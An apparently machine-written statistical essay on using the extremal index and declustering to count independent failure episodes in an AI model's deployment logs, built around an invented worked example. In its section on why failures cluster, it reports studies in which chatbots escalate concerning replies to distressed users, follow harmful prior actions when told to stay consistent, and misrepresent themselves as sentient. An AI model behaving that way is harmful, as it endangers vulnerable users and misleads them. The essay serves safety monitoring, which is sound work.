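# Counting independent failure episodes in an AI model's logs: declustering and the extremal index

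## Flagged outputs, episodes and the extremal index

The extremal index, written θ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the extreme values in a sequence cluster together. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest observations in a dataset. A value of 1 means that extremes arrive one at a time, as they do in independent data, and a value of 0.25 means that they arrive in groups of roughly four. Declustering sorts the extremes into groups by a stated rule so that an analyst can count the groups.

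Both tools help count the independent failures in a deployed AI model's log. Suppose a grader gives each logged response a severity score (higher meaning more harmful), and 20 responses score above a chosen threshold. The usual error bars on a failure rate assume 20 separate pieces of evidence. But if one user found a bad prompt and sent it eight times, the eight outputs are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

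### An invented log

The log below is an invention, small enough that a reader can check every formula by hand. It holds n = 100,000 responses in the order in which the model produced them. N = 20 of them are flagged outputs, meaning that their severity score lies above the threshold u; statisticians call these exceedances. The first flagged output sits at position 5,000. After that come 19 gaps, a gap being the difference in position between one flagged output and the next:

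1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 21000, 9000, 30000, 1, 2, 1, 40, 1, 14000, 12000, 1, 2

Adding up the gaps gives the positions, and by eye they fall into six groups.

| Episode | Positions of the flagged outputs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000; 5,001; 5,002; 5,004; 5,005; 5,006; 5,009; 5,010 | 8 |
| 2 | 26,010 | 1 |
| 3 | 35,010 | 1 |
| 4 | 65,010; 65,011; 65,013; 65,014; 65,054; 65,055 | 6 |
| 5 | 79,055 | 1 |
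| 6 | 91,055; 91,056; 91,058 | 3 |

An episode, or cluster, is a group of flagged outputs that the analyst treats as one independent failure, and C is the number of episodes. Here C = 6, but that count involves a judgement because the fourth episode contains a gap of 40. A stricter analyst would split it into a group of four and a group of two, giving C = 7. We cannot tell from the positions alone which count is right.

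### The baseline: independent responses

The natural comparison is a log whose responses are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. If F(u) is the probability that a response scores at or below u, then each response has the same small probability p = 1 − F(u) of being a flagged output, and the number of flagged outputs follows a binomial distribution with mean np. When n is large and p is small, a Poisson distribution with mean τ = np closely approximates this binomial distribution and is easier to work with. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly k flagged outputs is e^(−τ) τ^k / k!.

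The case k = 0 is the one that leads to the extremal index. A log has no flagged outputs exactly when its highest score is at or below u, and for independent responses that means multiplying F(u) by itself n times:

P(no flagged output in n responses) = F(u)^n ≈ e^(−τ)

In the invented log, the flag rate is 20/100,000 = 0.0002. If responses were independent, a stretch of 10,000 would have two flagged outputs on average, and would have none with probability 0.9998^10,000, or about 0.135. One or two of the log's ten such stretches should therefore have no flagged outputs, but four have none. Ten stretches are weak evidence, but the gaps between flagged outputs leave little doubt that the flagged outputs are not independent. Under independence, the chance that the next flagged output comes within three positions is 1 − 0.9998³, or about 0.0006. The expected number of gaps that short among the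 log's 19 is therefore about 0.01, but the actual number is 13.

### The definition

Extreme value theory states its results as limits. With a fixed threshold, a long enough log would be almost sure to contain a flagged output, and the limit would be uninformative. The theory therefore raises the threshold as the log grows, choosing u_n so that the expected number of flagged outputs settles at a fixed value τ:

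n(1 − F(u_n)) → τ

For independent responses this is equivalent to P(M_n ≤ u_n) → e^(−τ), where M_n is the highest severity score among the n responses. In 1983 Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, took up sequences whose terms depend on one another. Such a sequence has extremal index θ if, for every τ > 0 and thresholds chosen as above,

P(M_n ≤ u_n) → e^(−θτ)

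Leadbetter's argument that a single number θ serves for every τ starts by cutting the log into k blocks of equal length. If responses far apart are nearly independent, the probability that the whole log has no flagged outputs is close to the k-th power of the probability that one block has none. One block has n/k responses, so at the same threshold its expected number of flagged outputs is τ/k. Let ψ(τ) be the limiting probability that a log with τ expected flagged outputs has none. Then ψ(τ/k) = ψ(τ)^(1/k) for every positive whole number k. The only positive, nonincreasing functions that satisfy this are the exponentials e^(−θτ) with θ ≥ 0.

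The same blocks show why θ cannot exceed 1. The probability that a block contains any flagged output is at most the expected number of flagged outputs in it, τ/k. The limiting probability of a clean log is therefore at least (1 − τ/k)^k, which tends to e^(−τ) as k grows. So in the limit, a clean log is at least as likely under dependence as under independence at the same flag rate.

Putting the two limits together gives the approximation that people use in practice:

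P(M_n ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

Six episodes, counted by eye, among the 20 flagged responses in the invented log give an estimate of θ = 6/20 = 0.3. The probability that a stretch of 10,000 responses stays clean is then 0.9998^3,000, or about 0.55, instead of 0.135. Five or six clean stretches out of ten would be typical, which is closer to the four observed.

Some sequences have no extremal index. Leadbetter cites an example by the probabilist O'Brien in which the limit does not exist, and also cites others in which θ is 0. These examples were constructed to make a point, and he expected θ to usually be well defined and most often equal to 1.

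### How to read θ

The extremal index θ gives an effective number of draws, nθ, which replaces n as the exponent in the distribution of the highest score. The highest score among 100,000 responses with θ = 0.3 behaves like the highest among 30,000 independent ones. By Leadbetter's theorem, if independent responses would all stay below some high level with probability ρ, the clustered ones do so with probability close to ρ^θ. With θ = 0.3, a 10% chance that independent responses all stay below the level corresponds to a chance of about 50% for the clustered ones, since 0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.50.

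This holds for the maximum but not for every other statistic. Hsing, Hüsler and Leadbetter pointed out in *On the Exceedance Point Process for a Stationary Sequence* (1988) that the second-highest value may come from the same cluster as the highest, which changes its distribution in a way that adjusting n cannot correct. For the same reason, nθ is not the right sample size for calculating an error bar on the failure rate. That calculation also needs the spread of episode sizes.

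**As the inverse of the mean episode size.** Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, derive this reading from blocks. Take a block of r responses and ask how many flagged outputs it contains on average, given that it contains at least one. The answer is the expected number in any block divided by the probability that a block has one:

r · P(X > u) / P(M_r > u) = 1/θ_n

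where X is the score of a single response and M_r the highest score in the block. Under mild conditions θ_n converges to Leadbetter's θ. In the invented log, a block of 10,000 responses has two flagged outputs on average and six blocks in ten have at least one, so the formula gives 2/0.6 = 3.33. The mean episode size in the table is also 20/6 = 3.33, because each episode happens to fall inside a block of its own.

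Hsing and colleagues prove in general only that θ is at most the inverse of the mean limiting cluster size, and they report counterexamples to equality by Rootzén and by R. L. Smith. Equality can fail when a shrinking share of clusters keeps growing in size, because those clusters can hold a fixed share of all the exceedances and yet vanish from the limiting distribution of cluster sizes. Equality holds when dependence dies out fast enough, for instance when terms more than some fixed distance apart are independent.

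**As the chance that a flagged output is the last of its episode.** This reading goes back to O'Brien. Auld and Papastathopoulos (2019), in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences*, give it as

θ_n = P(the next responses, up to a set distance, all stay at or below u | this one is above u)

with θ_n tending to θ as the log grows, provided that the distance grows too but remains a vanishing fraction of n. The smaller this probability, the more often one extreme leads straight into another. It agrees with the previous reading by simple counting: every episode has exactly one last member, so the share of flagged outputs that come last is C/N. In the invented log that is the outputs at 5,010, 26,010, 35,010, 65,055, 79,055 and 91,058, six out of 20. O'Brien's version has the advantage, as Buriticá and colleagues note, of not needing a definition of a cluster at all. (The analyst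 who estimates it still has to choose the distance.)

A toy sequence illustrates the three readings. Each term is the larger of two neighbouring values in a series of independent random numbers, so every very large number appears twice in a row. Hsing and colleagues use this as their simplest example, with clusters of size 2 and θ = 1/2. An exceedance is equally likely to be the first or second of its pair, so the chance that it is the last is also 1/2. With windows of three instead of two, Buriticá and colleagues get clusters that are typically of size 3, and θ = 1/3.

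An analyst cannot infer θ from the autocorrelation of the severity scores, because sequences with the same autocorrelation can have different values of θ. Suppose each term of a sequence equals φ times the previous term plus fresh noise. If the noise is normal, the absolute values of the sequence have θ = 1 for any φ strictly between −1 and 1, however strong the correlation between neighbours. If the noise instead follows Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom, which produces large shocks far more often, Buriticá and colleagues give θ = 1 − |φ|^α. With φ = 0.9 and α = 4, θ is 0.34, or about three exceedances per cluster.

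In the normal case, however, θ = 1 describes the limit as the threshold rises indefinitely, and some clustering may remain at any threshold a real data set can support. Ferreira (2018), in *Heuristic Tools for the Estimation of the Extremal Index*, simulated a normal sequence of this kind and found a high bias in the estimates of θ.

### Episodes as a compound Poisson process

The extremal index also determines how often episodes occur. Dividing every position in the log by n rescales the log to the interval from 0 to 1. The first episode of the invented log then lies between 0.0500 and 0.0501. As n grows and episodes stay short relative to the log, each one shrinks to a single point that represents several flagged outputs.

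For independent responses, those points form a Poisson process with rate τ, meaning that they fall at random and independently of one another, and each represents one flagged output. Leadbetter showed in 1983 that under dependence the positions of the clusters still form a Poisson process, but at the lower rate θτ. Hsing and colleagues proved in 1988 that if the exceedances have a limiting process, it must be compound Poisson, meaning that episodes arrive at random and each contains a random number of flagged outputs, drawn independently from the same distribution, π. The episodes count as independent failures because, in the limit, knowing that one has occurred doesn't help predict when the next will come or how large it will be.

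Robert (2009), in *Inference for the Limiting Cluster Size Distribution of Extreme Values*, writes out the resulting probabilities for the number of flagged outputs. The probability of none is e^(−θτ), as before. The probability of exactly m, for m ≥ 1, is

p(m) = Σ (from j = 1 to m) e^(−θτ) (θτ)^j / j! · π_j(m)

where π_j(m) is the probability that j episodes contain m flagged outputs between them. Each term of the sum is the chance of j episodes times the chance that their sizes add up to m.

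In a stretch of 10,000 responses, again with τ = 2, θτ = 0.6 and the six episode sizes of the invented log as π, the chance of exactly eight flagged outputs is about 0.057. A single episode of size 8 contributes 0.6 · e^(−0.6) · 1/6 ≈ 0.055, and combinations of smaller episodes contribute the rest. A plain Poisson count with the same mean of 2 gives a probability of 0.0009. An operator who assumed independence would take eight flagged outputs in one stretch as proof that something had changed, even though a process with these episodes produces exactly eight about once in 17 stretches.

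Borovkov and Novak (2010) proved in *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* that any distribution on the positive integers can be the limiting cluster-size distribution π of some stationary sequence. So θ alone does not determine how large the episodes get. In a sequence due to L. de Haan, every shock is multiplied by a factor ρ at each step, and the largest remaining shock sets the current value. This sequence has θ = 1 − ρ, and its cluster sizes follow a geometric distribution. With ρ = 0.7, its mean cluster size is 3.33, the same as in the invented log, but only 30% of its clusters are single exceedances, compared with half of the episodes in the log. The distribution of episode sizes therefore has to be estimated from data, and the log's six episodes provide very little information about it.

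### The two conditions

These limits assume that the log is stationary and that extremes far apart in it are nearly independent. In a stationary log, statistical behaviour does not change along the sequence, so a window of 1,000 responses follows the same probabilities wherever it sits.

Leadbetter's version of the second requirement, which he calls D(u_n), applies to any two sets of positions where one set is entirely earlier than the other and the gap between them is at least l. The probability that every response in both sets stays at or below u_n must be close to the product of the probabilities for each set, and the discrepancy must tend to zero for some l that is itself a vanishing fraction of n. The condition concerns only the event that no response crosses the threshold, so ordinary scores below it can depend on the past in almost any way. The compound Poisson result needs a somewhat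 stronger condition, Δ(u_n), which covers every event defined by which responses cross the threshold and which do not.

Neither condition restricts what happens at close range. Earlier work on dependent sequences had added a local condition, which Leadbetter calls D′(u_n), that makes a second exceedance soon after a first one vanishingly unlikely. With it, θ = 1 and the extremes look independent. Leadbetter shows that most of the classical theory still holds without this condition, with θ as the correction. This suits a model's log, because the method allows for bursts of failures within a conversation. However, it does not cover a model update halfway through the log or a flaw that resurfaces for unrelated users weeks apart.

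### Origins and uses

Auld and Papastathopoulos trace the study of extremes in dependent sequences to Watson in 1954, Berman in 1964 and Loynes in 1965. Leadbetter credits Chernick, who extended a result of Loynes, with showing that the limit must have the form e^(−θτ). Leadbetter's 1983 paper gave general conditions for θ to exist, and his 1988 paper with Hsing and Hüsler described the whole process of exceedances. Auld and Papastathopoulos cite a 1987 paper for O'Brien's formula, while Ferreira cites one from 1974. Ferreira also shows that the different interpretations of θ matter in practice because each leads to its own way of estimating it.

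The method is mainly used in environmental science and finance. In a series of daily temperatures, a cluster of extremes may be a heatwave, and a planner who counts each hot day as a separate event will misjudge how often heatwaves occur. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) declusters data as a routine preparatory step because the standard formulas for the size of extremes assume independent observations. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026), which takes finance as its example, estimates the number of independent clusters by multiplying the number of exceedances by the extremal index, θ.

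A more recent use is in control engineering, where a controller must keep a system within safe limits despite occasional large disturbances. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) derives θ for such a system and uses it to correct the safety constraint. Counting every exceedance as a separate episode allows too little risk at each planned step, so the correction multiplies the permitted risk per step by 1/θ.

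As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an application of the extremal index to a language model's logs. *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models, but to model the length of responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses rare harmful outputs, but one query at a time. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, so it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It does not use the order of responses in a log.

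The closest work on clustering is *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, which applies several checks to each attempt at a task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the individual checks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed whole tasks 13.8% of the time, but it passed them 28.7% of the time. Twelve of the 15 models showed the same pattern, with failures concentrated in some attempts and absent from others. These failures share a task rather than occurring close together in a stream of traffic, so the benchmark gives a reason to expect θ below 1 in a deployment log but no indication of its value.

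## Why failures in model logs come in groups

Flagged outputs can cluster for five reasons. A model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, a conversation that has turned harmful tends to stay harmful, people send the same risky prompt more than once, a few users account for many of the risky messages, and a faulty update affects many conversations at once. The evidence for the first reason is experimental and fairly strong. The evidence for the others is patchier, and little of it comes from ordinary deployment traffic.

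Each reason produces a different pattern in the gaps between failures. The patterns described here are for a log that keeps each conversation's responses together. In a log sorted only by time, responses from other conversations would fall between the failures and lengthen the gaps.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

A chatbot generates each response from the conversation so far, including its earlier responses. If an earlier wrong answer raises the chance of another, failures will cluster within conversations.

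In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its value to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but their accuracy per turn declined as the conversation went on. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the real history with an artificial one in which they set the share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this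 effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

Harder problems show a similar effect. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, placing one or two wrong draft solutions in the context before the model answered. Performance typically fell by 10–20%, though the range was wide. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a single wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 52% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, solutions written after a wrong draft resembled its structure more than solutions written without one did.

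The number of earlier mistakes matters too. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues found that the accuracy of three small open-weight models fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer in the context and by 24–62% after five. On a multiple-choice science test, they also picked a wrong option at random and put it in the context ten times as the model's own earlier answer. For each of seven small models, at least 75% of the wrong answers that followed were that same option, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. A run of failures in one conversation may therefore be the same failure repeated, which is a good reason to count it once.

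All three studies measured task errors, such as wrong sums, not harmful outputs. Even for task errors, the effect isn't universal. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Cheng and colleagues' models also reasoned first but still showed the effect. A likely explanation is that Cheng and colleagues told their models to check the draft, whereas the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

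The closest test for harm is *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026). Each of its 100 scenarios opens with three harmful actions that the model has supposedly already taken, and the model then picks its next action from two safe and two unsafe options. The strongest of the 17 models picked an unsafe option less than 4% of the time. When the prompt also told these models to stay consistent with the earlier steps, they did so 91–98% of the time. With the same instruction after a harmless history, the rate stayed below 7%. A harmful history therefore had little effect on these models by itself, but a large effect when the prompt told them to stay consistent with it. Role-play products come close to giving this instruction by design, because their characters are supposed to stay in character.

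In a log, this kind of dependence would appear as runs of very short gaps between failures that end when the conversation ends. A run can end sooner if the mistakes drop out of the model's context. When Sinha and colleagues limited a model's context to its most recent turns, the model stayed accurate for longer.

### Conversations that turn harmful and stay harmful

The most detailed evidence on harm within a conversation concerns mental health. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one model play users with conditions such as psychosis, mania and depression, while another scored each chatbot reply for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots (6,329 turns), the scores rose as conversations went on. The researchers sorted the conversations into four types: those where scores stayed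 low, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Conversations where scores jumped and stayed high would produce a long run of flagged outputs in a log.

Scores could rise during a conversation because one bad reply leads to the next, or because the simulated user pushes harder. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, rewrote it to be safer, and continued the conversation from both versions. Over the next five turns, the rewritten branch scored an estimated 0.41 lower, and the difference showed no significant sign of fading. This result shows that at least some of the persistence comes from the model's own earlier reply.

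The audit is less useful for estimating how large episodes get. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and each conversation ended after ten turns or as soon as the model playing the user flagged a failure, which cut off the run of failures an analyst would want to count. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, kept counting after the first unsafe reply. They found that the share of safe replies to a persistently hostile simulated user fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% about 50 replies later.

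*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 people who talked to role-play characters for seven days. An automated filter, with human checks, flagged about one in six of the 17,305 message pairs, mostly for violence or harassment in fictional scenes. On average, the first flag came 13–46% of the way through a day's interaction and the last came at 51–93%, with the two typically 30–60% of the interaction apart. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that risk emerges after some build-up and then persists.

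Independent flags would look much the same, however. If k flags fall at random in a day's conversation, the first comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through and the last k/(k + 1) of the way. For two to four flags, that puts the first at 20–33% and the last at 67–80%, a span of 33–60%. Participants with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety show a hint of real clustering. They averaged 5.6 flags per person per day, which would span about 70% of the conversation if placed at random, but their actual spans were around 40–50%. The average span would also be shorter if a few people had most of the group's flags. The gaps between successive flags would be better evidence of clustering than the positions of the first and last.

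Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real multi-turn chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* and found that 36.4% of user turns needed nothing from earlier in the conversation. Responses were often as good when the context held only the latest exchange as when it held the whole conversation. This suggests that dependence on earlier turns usually fades within a few turns, but errors can outlast the exchange that produced them. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method and three turns later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. This example and the five-turn effect in the mental-health audit make it unsafe to assume that one or two harmless responses end an episode.

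### The same prompt again

Whatever makes a prompt risky is present in every copy of it, even when the copies are in separate conversations and share no context. The mental-health audit provides indirect evidence of this effect. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of user profile and chatbot three times from scratch, and about three quarters of the variation in scores was between combinations rather than between repeats (an intraclass correlation of 0.75). Part of that variation comes from differences between chatbots, which a log from a single model would not contain. Still, a set-up that went badly once tended to go badly again. Harm probabilities can differ between queries by orders of magnitude, so a few copies of a risky prompt can produce more flagged outputs than thousands of ordinary messages.

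People sometimes copy prompts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several conversations and kept refining it. This is a single case, and nobody seems to have measured how common this is in ordinary traffic.

The gaps between flagged outputs depend on why people resend a prompt. If someone retries until the model complies and then stops, the log contains many unflagged responses and one flagged output, so there is no cluster. If they keep using the prompt that worked, the log contains a run of flagged outputs with short gaps. If they share the prompt, other people may trigger more flagged outputs weeks later, many thousands of positions further along in the log.

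### A few users with many messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Turning these shares into messages per person requires the average number of messages that a user sends. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put usage in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or 25.7 each. Then

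flagged messages per flagged user = 25.7 × 0.0001 / 0.0007 ≈ 3.7

This is the block formula for 1/θ from the previous section, with one user's week as the block. It divides the expected number of flagged messages by the probability of at least one. If each message independently had a 0.01% chance of showing these signs, about 0.26% of users would have at least one such message in a week, and nearly all of those users would have exactly one. OpenAI's figure for users is just over a quarter of that 0.26%.

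The same calculation works for the other two categories that OpenAI reports.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 3.7 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.1 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 8.6 |

The last row is probably too high, because the share of messages includes implicit signs while the share of users covers only explicit ones. A published 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, so rounding alone could put the first result anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.5. The usage figures are also three months older than the shares. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably for events this rare, and that its detection produces some false positives. If the false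 positives fall on unrelated users, they push the ratio towards 1 and hide some of the clustering.

These figures describe users' messages, not model failures. A person in crisis may write ten worrying messages and get ten good replies. But the figures do show that the occasions for a certain kind of failure are concentrated in a small group of people, so the failures probably are too. They don't show whether one person's messages came in a single conversation or were spread over the week.

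In Deng and colleagues' data, participants with low distress scores made up 56% of the users and produced 53% of the message pairs, but 76% of the flagged ones. They averaged about 39 flagged pairs each over the week, compared with 12 to 19 in the other three groups. Some people use chatbots far more heavily. Moore and colleagues analysed the logs of 19 people who had all reported psychological harm, and these logs averaged about 20,600 messages each, counting both sides. If half of those came from the user, someone sending 25.7 messages a week would need nearly eight years to send as many. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages in these logs. One such user could supply most of the flagged outputs in a model's logs.

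### One update, many conversations

A model's developer can change its behaviour for everyone at once. Chatterji and colleagues mention that ChatGPT receives occasional updates to its weights and to its system prompt, the instructions that accompany every query. If such an update weakens a safeguard, failures become more common across unrelated users until someone reverses the update. (A later section discusses a documented case.) The flagged outputs then share a cause but not a conversation, user or prompt. The gaps between them become shorter than usual for a while, though not necessarily as short as those within a single conversation.

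### A two-state model

The simplest model of clustering has two states, flagged and unflagged, and the state of each response depends only on the one before it. Let a be the probability that the response after a flagged one is flagged too. An episode of size k then needs k − 1 continuations and one stop:

P(size = k) = a^(k−1) (1 − a)

The number of flagged outputs in an episode has a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − a). A flagged output is the last of its episode with probability 1 − a, so the extremal index θ equals 1 − a.

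The definition of θ gives the same answer. Let b be the probability that an unflagged response leads to a flagged one, and p the overall flag rate. Flagged outputs come either after flagged responses or after unflagged ones, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, and when failures are rare b ≈ p(1 − a). A log stays clean only if its first response is unflagged and none of the other n − 1 starts an episode:

P(no flagged output in n responses) = (1 − p)(1 − b)^(n−1) ≈ e^(−nb) ≈ e^(−(1−a)τ)

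where τ = np is the expected number of flagged outputs.

In the invented log, nine of the 20 flagged outputs have another flagged output directly after them (the nine gaps of 1). That gives a = 9/20 = 0.45, θ = 0.55 and 11 episodes rather than six. The model is too strict for this log because it ends an episode at a single harmless reply in the middle of a bad conversation.

A small extension fixes this. Suppose that a bad stretch continues from one response to the next with probability s, and that each response in it scores above the threshold with probability q. Now let a be the probability that another flagged output follows before the stretch ends. For that to happen, the stretch must continue, and the next response must either be a flagged output itself or leave the same chance a still to come. So a = s(q + (1 − q)a), which rearranges to

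a = sq / (1 − s(1 − q))

With s = 0.78 and q = 0.65, a is 0.507/0.727, or about 0.70. That matches the count by eye, in which 14 of the 20 flagged outputs have a successor in the same episode and θ = 0.3. Under this version, the gap of 40 in the fourth episode would require 39 unflagged responses in a row while the stretch continued, and the probability of that is 0.273^39, practically zero. An analyst who trusted the model would therefore split that episode in two, while one who thought the user had dropped a subject and come back to it would keep it as one.

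Both versions assume that a stays the same throughout an episode, but in this log it may rise after the first flagged output. Three of the six episodes continue past that output, a rate of 0.5. From the second flagged output onwards, episodes continue at 11 of 14 chances, a rate of 0.79. Six episodes are far too few to establish a difference, but Nam and colleagues' results give a reason to expect one, since their models did worse as mistakes accumulated in the context. If a does rise, a real log would contain more single failures and more very large episodes than a geometric distribution with the same mean predicts.

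The same numbers could also arise from a mix of two kinds of conversation. Suppose that some conversations never produce a second failure, while in others each failure is followed by another with probability 0.8. These probabilities stay fixed within each conversation, yet the pooled probability of another failure is higher after the second failure than after the first, because only the second kind of conversation gets that far. The two explanations are hard to separate using a log alone, but experiments that edit the conversation history can separate them, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong sums and Weilnhammer and colleagues did with a single rewritten reply.

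### Fading dependence, lasting differences and shared shocks

The distinction matters because the theory behind the extremal index requires extremes far apart in the log to be nearly independent. The two-state model meets that requirement. The probability of a flagged output k responses after another is

p + (1 − p)(a − b)^k

With a = 0.7 and the log's flag rate of 0.0002, this probability is about 2.8% after 10 responses, 0.03% after 25, and indistinguishable from the ordinary 0.02% after 50. Mistakes in the context and harmful conversations plausibly behave like this, and so fit the theory directly, because their influence fades over several turns or ends with the conversation.

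Lasting differences between users or prompts cause grouping that does not fade with time. Suppose that one user in 1,000 gets a flagged output from 10% of responses, that everyone else gets one from 0.01%, and that all users send the same number of messages. The overall flag rate is again about 0.0002. About half of all flagged outputs come from the risky users, so after one flagged output, the chance that any later response to the same user is flagged is about 5%, or 250 times the overall rate. It is still 5% a month later, however many responses to other users come in between. If the single flagged outputs at positions 26,010, 35,010 and 79,055 in the invented log all came from one such user, the six episodes would amount to only four independent failures, and we could not tell this from the gaps. A prompt that passes from user to user causes the same problem, and user IDs would not help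 detect it.

A faulty update breaks a different assumption, that the log is stationary. Suppose an update raises the flag rate tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.002, for 10,000 responses. That period would contain about 20 flagged outputs, with an average gap of 500 positions. If they were otherwise independent, only about 8% of the gaps would be 40 or shorter. A rule that joined flagged outputs up to 40 positions apart would therefore count 18 or 19 episodes, even though there was one cause.

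## Preparing the log: order, score and threshold

Before estimating anything, an analyst has to choose an order for the responses, a severity score and a threshold. A poor choice of any of these can change the episode count severalfold.

### One sequence from many conversations

The extremal index describes a single sequence. A deployed model holds many conversations at once, and a log in order of arrival mixes them together. If 1,000 conversations take turns, successive responses in the same conversation are 1,000 positions apart.

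The first episode of the invented log has gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1, which is plausible if the model served one conversation at a time. If that conversation were interleaved with 999 others, the gaps between the same eight flagged outputs would be 1,000 times as large. The run length r is the number of consecutive unflagged responses that ends an episode, so a gap greater than r starts a new one. With r = 5, the eight outputs form one episode in the original order and eight episodes in the interleaved order.

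A run length of 3,000 would join them again, but the episode would now stretch over 10,000 positions. At the invented log's rate of six episodes per 100,000 responses, an average of 0.6 unrelated episodes would start in that stretch. There is a 45% chance (1 − e^(−0.6)) that at least one would start there and be merged with the first. (If episodes were 100 times rarer, the chance would be only 0.6%.) Traffic also affects the gaps between failures. If the number of active conversations drops from 1,000 by day to 100 at night, the gaps in the same run of failures shrink from 1,000 positions to 100, so no single run length suits both periods.

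Other fields have the same difficulty. Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, notes that in systems with many components, it is unclear how to number the components so that their lifetimes form a stationary sequence, or whether any numbering would work. Lebedev extends the extremal index to more general collections, but the two definitions can give different values for the same collection, and a value can exceed 1. It is simpler to build sequences that the ordinary theory covers, and there are three obvious ways to do this with a log.

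| Sequence | Groups it can reveal | Groups it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One per conversation | Runs of failures within a conversation | Repeats in a new conversation, prompts shared between users, faulty updates |
| One per user | The same runs, plus a user who reuses a prompt or returns to a subject | Prompts shared between users, faulty updates, one person with several accounts |
| All responses in order of arrival | Bursts across unrelated users, such as those after a faulty update | Runs within a conversation, if many conversations are active at once |

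Suppose a log has six flagged outputs. User A gets two in successive responses and a third the next day, after pasting the same prompt into a new conversation. A week later, users B, C and D get one each within an hour of a faulty update. Treating each conversation as a separate sequence gives five episodes. Treating each user's outputs as a sequence gives four, if the run length is long enough to join A's two conversations. Putting all outputs in order of arrival and joining flagged ones less than an hour apart gives three. The failures had only two causes, A's prompt and the update. Joining flagged outputs that are grouped in either the user sequences or the arrival sequence gives the correct count here, but in a busy log it would also merge unrelated failures that occur in the same hour.

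Conversations are the best starting point, because the evidence for dependence is strongest there and much of that dependence ends when the conversation does. A second count by user is a useful check, because a much lower count is a sign that some users keep having the same failure. For example, if the invented log's three single flagged outputs all came from one user who received 60 responses, they would lie within 60 positions of one another in that user's sequence.

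### Separate sequences, missing scores and duplicates

Much of the software for this work handles weather records, which may cover only the summers of several years. A heatwave at the end of one summer should not be put in the same cluster as one at the start of the next. extRemes' *Decluster Data Above a Threshold* documents a function in the statistical language R that lets users give each observation a group label and never clusters observations with different labels together. For a model's log, the label would be a conversation or user ID. The exdex package, which Northrop and Christodoulides (2026) document in *Estimation of the Extremal Index*, takes a table with one column per sequence and combines the evidence from all of them, assuming the columns are independent.

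Averaging separate estimates from each conversation can give a much higher result than pooling the evidence. Most conversations have one flagged output or none, and the function in Stephenson's *Estimates of the Extremal Index* (2018) returns 1 for a sequence with a single exceedance and no number for a sequence with none. If each episode of the invented log came from its own conversation, the six estimates would be 1/8, 1, 1, 1/6, 1 and 1/3, which average 0.60. The pooled estimate is 6/20 = 0.30. The average is too high because it gives a conversation with one flagged output as much weight as a conversation with eight.

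Short sequences also cut off the gaps between flagged outputs. If a conversation ends two responses after a flagged output, nobody knows whether a third response would have been harmful. The exdex package can treat such a gap as being at least as long as the observed part.

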